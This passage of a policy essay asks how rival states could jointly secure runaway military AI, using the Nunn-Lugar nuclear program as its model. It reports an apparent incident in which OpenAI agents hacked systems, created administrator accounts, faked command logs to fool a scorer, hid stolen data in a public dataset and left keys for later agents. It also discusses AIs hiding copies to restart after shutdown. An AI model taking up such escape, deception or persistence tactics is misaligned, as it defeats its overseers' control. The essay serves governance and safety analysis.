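- **July 5:** After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken over the software store, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
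- **July 20:** OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, a day after a new alert.
- **July 23:** Staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family.
- **July 29:** OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

This was not a runaway in the strict sense, because the models ran on computers OpenAI controlled and it shut nearly all of them down within days of understanding the problem. But the agents had been at large for twelve days by then, and OpenAI's first count of its running models was wrong. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access.

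METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the questions and dates and could remove confidential information, although METR says any important removals are noted in the report. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and left much of the reading to AI agents because the material was so long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, so the account of the shutdown comes from OpenAI.

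The broad numbers are probably sound, because METR could check them against the messages. We can only infer how far they apply to armed forces. A military might isolate its systems better than OpenAI did, but it would also train agents to break into networks and stay there.

### What would have to be secured

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. The table adapts that list to a military system and adds what would let the system come back after a shutdown. The judgments in the table are inferences, since nobody has tried this.

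| Part | Can the owner count it? | Can anyone guard it like a warhead? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Mostly. Large data centers are hard to hide, but single chips are not. | Yes. Guards can control the building, and engineers can cut the power. |
| Networks | Cables and switches, yes. Possible routes out, no. | Partly. The owner can unplug a site but not the whole internet. |
| Stored model weights | Yes, if it kept good records. | Yes, while they stay in known storage. |
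| Other copies | No. | Only after somebody finds them. |
| Accounts and passwords | On its own systems, yes. Elsewhere, no. | No. Someone has to cancel them one by one. |
| Connected weapons | Yes. | Yes. Crews can disconnect or disarm them by hand. |

Chips, power and connected weapons most resemble the Soviet arsenal, and a crew could secure many of them without understanding the AI. Accounts resemble it much less. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the software store used for messages. The agents had also used other people's accounts at outside companies, where OpenAI could not simply cancel them.

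Hidden copies are the worst problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centers as fairly straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to follow the news and restart it when the emergency measures end. This scenario is speculative, and such an AI would run very slowly. But the keys left behind at OpenAI show on a small scale why it is unsafe to reconnect everything as soon as the agents stop.

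Once a runaway AI has spread beyond buildings its owner can find, the remaining options are bad. Vermeer looked at three that the United States might carry out alone: shutting down the internet, releasing another AI to hunt the first, and exploding nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so a data center might survive while the power grid around it failed. Unless other governments had agreed in advance, the explosions would look to them exactly like a nuclear first strike. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, which is a good reason to act before the AI spreads.

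### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They fall into four groups:

1. the early years of the technology, when scientists first tried to control it;
2. strategy and the risk of war;
3. international bodies and treaties;
4. safety rules within a country.

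Ding's study of when states share nuclear safety technology is the closest to the Nunn-Lugar program. Most of the other works are about preventing danger or agreeing on limits, and contain little about what a government should do when a rival has already lost control. The review left out works that mainly propose extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons, so it probably understates how much scholars have written about military AI.

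Many of the 43 works warn that the two technologies differ. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies build most of it, and governments don't agree on how dangerous it is, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Several writers therefore focus on chips, which are physical objects made by a small number of companies and could play the part in AI controls that uranium plays in nuclear ones. One of them, Baker, thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as verifying past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Hatz also reports two objections: chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and controls on hardware may no longer be enough once a developer has released a model's weights. Nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent of that release.

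Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that would not work, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison hard to refute, since both a match and a mismatch count as lessons. A more demanding test is to check whether AI shares each of the features that made Nunn-Lugar work.

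### Feature by feature

The left side of this table comes from the program's history, while the right side is inference, supported in places by what happened at OpenAI.

| Feature | Soviet arsenal in 1991 | Runaway military AI | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Each warhead reportedly had a serial number | The owner can count chips but not hidden copies | Nobody can tell when the job is finished |
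| Copying | A new warhead needed fissile material and a factory | A new copy needs storage and a connection | A thief can take the weights and leave the original in place |
| Speed | Warheads moved by truck and train | Weights can move in minutes | Help negotiated after the escape may come too late |
| Resistance | Only people could resist | The system itself might hide or fight back | Its logs may be false |
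| Civil use | Warheads had none | Civilians may use the same chips and networks | A shutdown hurts the owner's economy |
| Secrecy | A fence works whatever is inside the warhead | Some fixes require access to code or weights | A helper could steal what it came to secure |
| Owner | Poor, breaking up and asking for help | Possibly rich, intact and suspicious | Money buys less access |

The evidence that runaway AI would resist efforts to regain control is weaker than the idea suggests. OpenAI's agents did a lot of research into falsifying their own records. They learned to run one command while making it look as if they had run another, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied contain such fakes. But the fakes were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the investigation,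 that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people and were instead trying to fool a scorer. A state trying to regain control would still have to consider whether the AI had falsified its records, whereas Nunn-Lugar auditors never had to consider whether the equipment they were checking had done so.

Russia lost nothing it needed when crews cut up an old missile, but a state that cut power to its largest data centers to stop runaway military AI might also shut down banks, hospitals or factories that relied on them. Its leaders would therefore be tempted to wait for better evidence. Keeping military systems in separate buildings would reduce this risk. Hatz describes a similar proposal by Hickey, who draws on a Cold War missile treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

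Secrecy is a harder problem with runaway military AI than with a poorly guarded arsenal. At Degelen Mountain, scientists could confirm that plutonium was present without learning its exact composition, but a specialist hunting for an AI inside a military network would see how the network is built. Even a list of data centers is sensitive. One strategy in Hatz's review, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on rivals being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure, so that neither dares to seek a decisive lead. A rival following that strategy could use a list handed over for safety to choose targets.

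The biggest difference may be the owner's condition. Russia let American teams in largely because it needed the money, and it found refusing easier once it had more. A leading AI power would probably have functioning ministries, skilled engineers and plenty of money from the start. It might also suspect its rival of causing the trouble, or of offering help in order to spy. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that in the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI power could easily see a rival's offer to secure its best AI the same way.

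During a runaway, however, even a rich state that could still pay its soldiers and run its courts would not know which of its own computers it could trust. This weakness might make it more willing to accept help than its wealth suggests, at least for a few days.

### Two calculations

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A connection of ten gigabits per second could send them in a little over 13 minutes. Nunn-Lugar aid took a year or more to arrive in quantity. In one year, the same connection could send the file about 39,000 times.

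The sizes are only illustrative, and a copied file can't run until it is on enough suitable chips. It would also have to leave unnoticed. OpenAI describes an agent that encrypted a stolen 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and hid them in a public dataset, but a terabyte is 62,500 times larger. One cheap precaution would be for the owner to limit outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. The same transfer would then take about nine days, long enough for a person to notice.

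Suppose a state has 100 poorly guarded warheads, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen over some period. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the state completely secures 95 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent, so most of the danger is gone even though the last five still matter.

With copies of an AI, the question is whether any one can start up again. The table applies the same formula to different chances. All the percentages are invented to show the pattern.

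| Chance that each remaining item causes a disaster | Risk with 100 left | Risk with 5 left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 10% | More than 99% | 41% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 97% |

If each copy has an even chance of restarting, deleting 95 out of 100 barely lowers the chance that at least one will. The survivors could also replace the deleted copies. If each one sent out a new copy every 13 minutes, the time a transfer takes, five would become 160 in a little over an hour, provided there were enough chips to run them. Warheads can't multiply, and among the weapons that Nunn-Lugar dealt with, only germs could grow back from a small remainder like this.

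Deleting copies can still reduce the risk if restarting is hard. If each copy has only a 1 percent chance of restarting, the numbers are the same as for warheads. The owner could lower that chance by controlling the chips a copy would need, canceling stolen accounts and fixing the flaws that let the system escape. The copies' chances would not be fully independent, so one good fix might stop them all. It would therefore make sense to secure the large data centers before hunting for files, because a hidden copy with nothing to run on is much less dangerous.

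### Where the comparison holds

Runaway military AI most resembles a poorly guarded arsenal in its physical parts. Data centers need buildings, electricity, cooling and many chips, and the owner knows where most of its own chips are. Fences, locks, inventories and hand-operated switches would help, as they did at Soviet depots, and could be in place years before anything went wrong. This similarity weakens as soon as the system can run well on ordinary computers.

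The danger would also be shared, although less reliably than with loose warheads. Hugging Face was hacked in the dispute between OpenAI's agents and their scorer, although it had no part in it. A military system that attacked foreign networks could similarly harm a rival state, which would then have to decide whether its enemy had ordered the attack. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response. Rivals would share a strong interest in getting that answer right. But if the system damaged only its owner's forces, a rival might prefer not to help.

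A rival can help only if the system's owner wants help. Nunn-Lugar teams got furthest where their hosts wanted the work done, as Kazakhstan did at Ulba. A rich AI power would have little use for a rival's money but might badly need its information. OpenAI had money and experts, but it still confirmed what its agents had done partly by comparing stolen passwords with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. If a military system had spread abroad, much of the evidence would be on computers its owner could not search.

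## What would rivals need in place to secure runaway military AI together?

No published plan seems to apply the Nunn-Lugar program to runaway military AI, though several works cover part of the problem. Hatz connects Ding's research on nuclear safety devices with a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", but a lock has to be in place before the system escapes. Gruetzemacher lists simultaneous shutdowns in several countries among the possible responses to a runaway AI, but leaves out the geopolitics of getting rivals to carry them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates why agreements might matter with a short story in which a rogue AI kills hundreds of people in a cyberattack and governments manage to delete every copy, but the story isn't a plan. The ranking, the incident and the suggested terms below are therefore inferences from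 the Nunn-Lugar record and these works.

### Five forms of help, ranked by access

In this table, the owner is the state whose AI has escaped and the helper is its rival.

| Form of help | Access the helper needs | What it could achieve | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and shared intelligence | None | The owner learns of the escape sooner, and the rival learns that nobody ordered an attack | The owner's loss of control, and how the rival found out |
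| Each state shutting down copies on its own territory | None, but the helper needs a way to recognize a copy | Removes copies the owner can't legally reach | The owner's model, if the rival keeps a copy |
| Denying computing power and network routes | None at the owner's sites, but the helper needs a list of addresses and accounts | Slows the spread and leaves hidden copies with less to run on | Networks and companies the owner's military relies on |
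| Lending tools or experts | Some contact with the owner's records or machines | Finds copies and flaws the owner missed | The owner's code and the helper's best methods |
| Outside staff on site | Entry to data centers or bases | Confirms that machines are off | The layout, equipment and security of the sites |

Warnings may matter more than anything else on the list, because the victim of a runaway AI can find out about it before the owner does, as happened with Hugging Face and OpenAI.

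A warning could also prevent a war. In RAND's exercise, current and former American officials and analysts had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, if China was responsible, but to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Beijing could resolve the uncertainty by telling Washington that the AI was Chinese and out of control, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. The AI's owner would have to support its claim with action, for example by visibly shutting down its own data centers.

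If each country shuts down the copies on its own territory, neither has to let foreigners in. The owner could help its rival find copies by sending a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file of model weights. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the model, but it changes if even one bit of the file does, so the search would miss a copy that had altered its own weights. The owner would probably also have to share the addresses the AI had contacted and the passwords it had stolen. Even then, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracing a rogue AI to particular machines could be "effectively impossible".

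The rival might also hand back or delete one copy of the AI while keeping another, and the owner could not check. Players in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and study versions of the rogue AI, and a rival's intelligence service would surely want the same. The owner might still be better off sharing the fingerprint, because any copy on the rival's territory has already leaked, and leaving it running would be worse.

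Denying a runaway AI computing power means closing rented accounts, shutting down parts of cloud services and cutting some network links. Gruetzemacher places these steps in the middle of three levels of severity, between isolating a single data center and turning off the power grid. Because an escaped AI can spread worldwide, Gruetzemacher expects stopping it to require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. But Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an emergency cutoff would continue after the emergency ended, because the United States already restricts China's access to computing power for competitive reasons. In November 2026, the Commerce Department took steps to limit Chinese use of overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

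Tools are harder for the owner to accept because they have to run on its systems. The most ambitious tool would be an AI that hunts the runaway, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need as much freedom as its target. It is hard to imagine any military letting a rival release such an AI on its networks. A simple scanning program is more realistic. The helper could publish the program's code, and the owner's staff could test it on an isolated machine, much as Russian institutes and Sandia tested each other's monitoring systems, and then run it themselves.

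A leading AI power has its own engineers, so outside staff might add the least help despite seeing the most. The outsiders would mainly confirm that the owner had done what it promised.

### An invented incident

This incident is invented, including both countries and all the numbers. Arvania and Belmark are rivals with strong armed forces and large AI industries. Arvania's army has trained an AI agent to break into enemy networks during a war.

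- **Hour 0:** During an exercise, the agent uses a stolen password to leave its test network. It copies itself to rented servers in both countries.
- **Hour 9:** A power company in Belmark loses control of several substations. Belmark suspects an Arvanian attack and puts its forces on alert.
- **Hour 11:** Arvanian engineers realize that their agent has escaped. Four officials have to approve any message to a foreign government.
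- **Hour 14:** An Arvanian duty officer calls Belmark on a line that does not use the internet. The officer says the agent is acting without orders and sends its fingerprint and a list of addresses.
- **Hour 15:** Belmark asks for proof. Arvania cuts power to the data center where the agent began, and Belmark sees traffic from there stop.
- **Hour 20:** At a time they have agreed on, both countries shut down every copy they know of and close the network links between them.
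- **Day 3:** Belmark finds two more copies, which had changed their weights and no longer matched the fingerprint.
- **Day 9:** The two countries begin reopening the links, one at a time. Belmark says it has deleted everything. Arvania has no way to confirm this.

Arvania lost three hours to its own procedures while Belmark was preparing for war, and real governments could easily lose more. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that an American executive order divides AI security tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead. When an American AI product had to stop, none of the five was involved. South Korea's emergency shutdown rule lets the head of any central government agency request a shutdown from another agency, the provider or the user. A foreign government that received a warning would struggle to know who could act on it.

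Belmark did not have to wait for the call, or trust a rival, to do something useful. RAND's players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind an attack. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and drones.

Both countries would need to keep closely to the agreed shutdown time, because copies still running in one could spread back to the other. Suppose Arvania deletes all its copies while ten are still running in Belmark, and each of these has a 5 percent chance per hour of getting a new copy back into Arvania. If Belmark deletes its copies six hours later, the chance that Arvania has to start again is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. With a delay of only ten minutes, it is about 8 percent. Closing the links between the countries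 first would lower it further.

### What they would have to agree on beforehand

Rivals would first need to agree on who may ask for help, and when. Each government could name one official, with deputies on duty at all hours, who can send a warning without a cabinet decision. Agreeing on when to send it is harder. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes eight criteria to apply in order, and stresses that escalation must come early enough for other countries to help contain the problem.

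Eight criteria may be too many for two suspicious militaries. They could start with a simpler rule, such as warning each other whenever a military AI is running without authorization outside its owner's networks. A low threshold would produce false alarms, and the rival would learn something about the owner's program from each one. That seems acceptable if a warning does not oblige anyone to do anything else.

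The contacts should know each other and practice together, because a runaway AI would not leave them years to build trust, unlike the work at Degelen Mountain. The line also has to work when the internet is down. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict, and RAND's players also wanted secure communications that would survive a large cyberattack.

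A rich AI power would have no reason to sign liability terms as one-sided as those Russia accepted in 1992. The two states would need to distinguish between damage caused by the help and damage caused by the AI. They could agree in advance not to sue each other over mistakes made while helping, such as a hospital losing its records when Belmark shuts down a data center at Arvania's request. Claims for damage caused by the AI, such as the damage to the substations, could wait for later talks. Agreeing that a warning is not an admission of responsibility would also help, since the owner's lawyers might otherwise advise it to stay silent.

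Rivals would also need a list of which secrets to share and which to withhold. The owner could promise to provide fingerprints, addresses, stolen passwords and times, but refuse to share its weights, training data or military targets. Russian and American weapons scientists sorted information in a similar way in the 1990s. Engineers could rehearse the exchange with a harmless program to find any gaps in the list before a crisis.

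Outsiders could confirm only part of a shutdown. They can see whether a known data center has stopped sending traffic, and perhaps whether it is still drawing power and giving off heat. Inspectors could check the switches. But these checks would not rule out copies elsewhere. In their agreement, the rivals should therefore promise to confirm only that named sites are off, and the search for hidden copies should continue.

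The two sides would also have to agree on when to turn their systems back on. A country losing money every hour its systems were off would want to restart early, and its neighbor would share the risk. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" so they can be checked.

Some safeguards could be automatic. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, preset cutoffs like those that halt a stock market during a crash. A breaker should also disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker itself. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce these now with little political difficulty, while harsher measures need approval at the level of national security. For rivals, though, an automatic cutoff has a serious flaw, because an enemy could trigger it just before an attack. It is probably safer for each state to install breakers around its own military AI than to connect them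 across a border.

International organizations might help with the side effects of runaway military AI. Chatham House argues that they can prepare emergency procedures and start using them without waiting for states to reach a new consensus. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. Such a body could keep banks working while two governments ordered their armies to turn off data centers, an order it has no power to give itself.

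A bilateral agreement would also leave out the countries where many copies might be running, and a cloud company in a third country has no duty to respond to either rival. Hatz also reports the criticism that "clubs" of technologically advanced states can deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has.

### Which technical work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks a state takes when it works on AI safety with a competitor. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose other national secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness. The paper then compares four areas of technical AI safety.

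| Area | Example | Main concern | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a data center uses | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and someone may build in a way to cheat | Lower |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting incidents | States may push standards that favor their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing center for safety research | Someone may misuse or tamper with it | Higher |
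| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | The tests may teach a rival how to get dangerous performance from its own models | Higher |

The first two areas include much of what a joint response to runaway military AI would need. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", rules on what information to share and with whom, and joint standards for protecting model weights, with outside checks that do not require access to the weights. For verification, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or provide its own. A similar agreement could limit what inspectors see at a data center to the one fact they came to check.

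Bucknall and colleagues suggest making cheating harder by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. That is good advice, but the tools are at an early stage. The ranking also reflects judgments about peacetime research and does not weigh the benefits of each area. In an emergency, a state might accept a risk it would never take for a research project.

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Under Ding's theory, such ties make it easier to share complex technology later. But most of the people who write joint papers on AI safety don't run military AI, and the people who do are the ones who would have to trust each other.

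RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It advises American experts to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, in case the two countries need to cooperate later, but to avoid technical matters where possible. Many safety techniques are also useful for making AI more capable:

- Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it follow American values, or those of the Chinese Communist Party.
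- A test of whether a model can hack could help train a model to hack.
- Research into how models work inside has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of chips.

The commentary also warns about what it calls "seatbelts and brakes". Just as a safer car lets its driver go faster, a military that trusts its AI more may give it more dangerous work. American officials similarly feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's army to keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch. Skilled Chinese researchers might discover the same things on their own, but RAND says that even a lead of months could matter. It prefers to discuss risk management and incident reporting, where the United States might also learn something. As of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

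RAND's advice is sound for ordinary cooperation, but it applies less well to an emergency. Helping a rival shut down a runaway AI does not make that AI more capable. The promise of help might make the rival a little more reckless beforehand, but it seems unlikely that many generals would take more risks because of it. RAND's caution also conflicts with the view of Bucknall and colleagues that rivals can do some technical work on verification fairly safely. Bucknall and colleagues are more persuasive about confirming a shutdown, because rivals cannot learn whether a data center is off from discussions of risk management alone.

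### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) points out that the statement was not binding.

The United States and China revived their talks under President Donald Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet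 Daily News) reported that economic officials from both sides discussed early warnings of threats and sharing information on risks.

Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House statement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement used "AI" and said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in names could matter if an incident involved a dangerous but not especially intelligent military system, because either side could argue that the channel did not cover it.

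The channel does not yet seem to be operating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 the two countries planned to use it for rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

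It is also unclear whether the November session took place, because as of early December there seems to be no public report that it met or was canceled. On November 23, the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The wording he reported leaves a lot open, including which actions count as major and what a human has to do to be involved. The understanding could reduce the chance of a runaway if it leads armies to give their systems less freedom. But it would not stop a system that had already escaped, because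 that system would be acting outside human control despite the rule.

In September the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This arrangement and the AI channel could both fail to cover runaway military AI. Economic officials have led the AI talks, but defense officials would know about the system that escaped. Unless the two governments connect the channels, a Chinese officer with an urgent warning might have to contact the US Treasury.

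Each country also needs its own emergency plan, because without one on either side, a hotline would mostly let the two governments report emergencies to each other. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Judging by its title, the guide is for companies that offer AI to the public, not for the army. Players in RAND's exercise thought the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the ability to carry one out.

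### The case against cooperation, and the case for it

Sceptics can argue that the best protection is to stay ahead. Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A state with better AI can find intruders faster and depends less on a rival's honesty. Cooperation could reduce that lead, and leaked secrets can't be taken back. Trump also opposes global rules. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

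The sceptics' case is strongest about the crisis itself. A government under attack would have to trust a message from its main suspect. A hostile state could falsely report a runaway to get its rival to shut down data centers or reveal how it searches its networks. It could also blame a real attack on a system it claimed to have lost. Even honest cooperation would compete with preparations for war, as RAND's players found. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the major powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

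Advocates reply that these are reasons to start early. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have discussed a dozen minor incidents would have some basis for judging whether a warning was genuine. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that crisis-management mechanisms and regular contact between officials could make relations more stable over the long term.

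Former American officials told Chow that talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's AI progress and weaknesses. That argument helps win support for talks in Washington, but it gives Beijing a strong reason to suspect that they are a way to gather intelligence. The same suspicion slowed the work at Degelen, and it was partly justified. If each side joins the AI dialogue mainly to study the other, both will send people who know little and will share very little of it.

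The two cases conflict less than they seem to, at least over the forms of help that need little access. Bessent wants the United States to keep its lead and also supports the warning channel. A warning gives away no technology, and a state that shuts down copies on its own territory is protecting itself. The sceptics are right about the forms that need the most access. Neither country is likely to let the other's experts into its military networks, and a plan that depended on this would fail when needed. Trump's objection to global rules does not apply to a channel between two governments, because such a channel regulates nobody. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could decide there who will answer a warning, and whether the channel covers military systems, without agreeing on any rules for AI developers.
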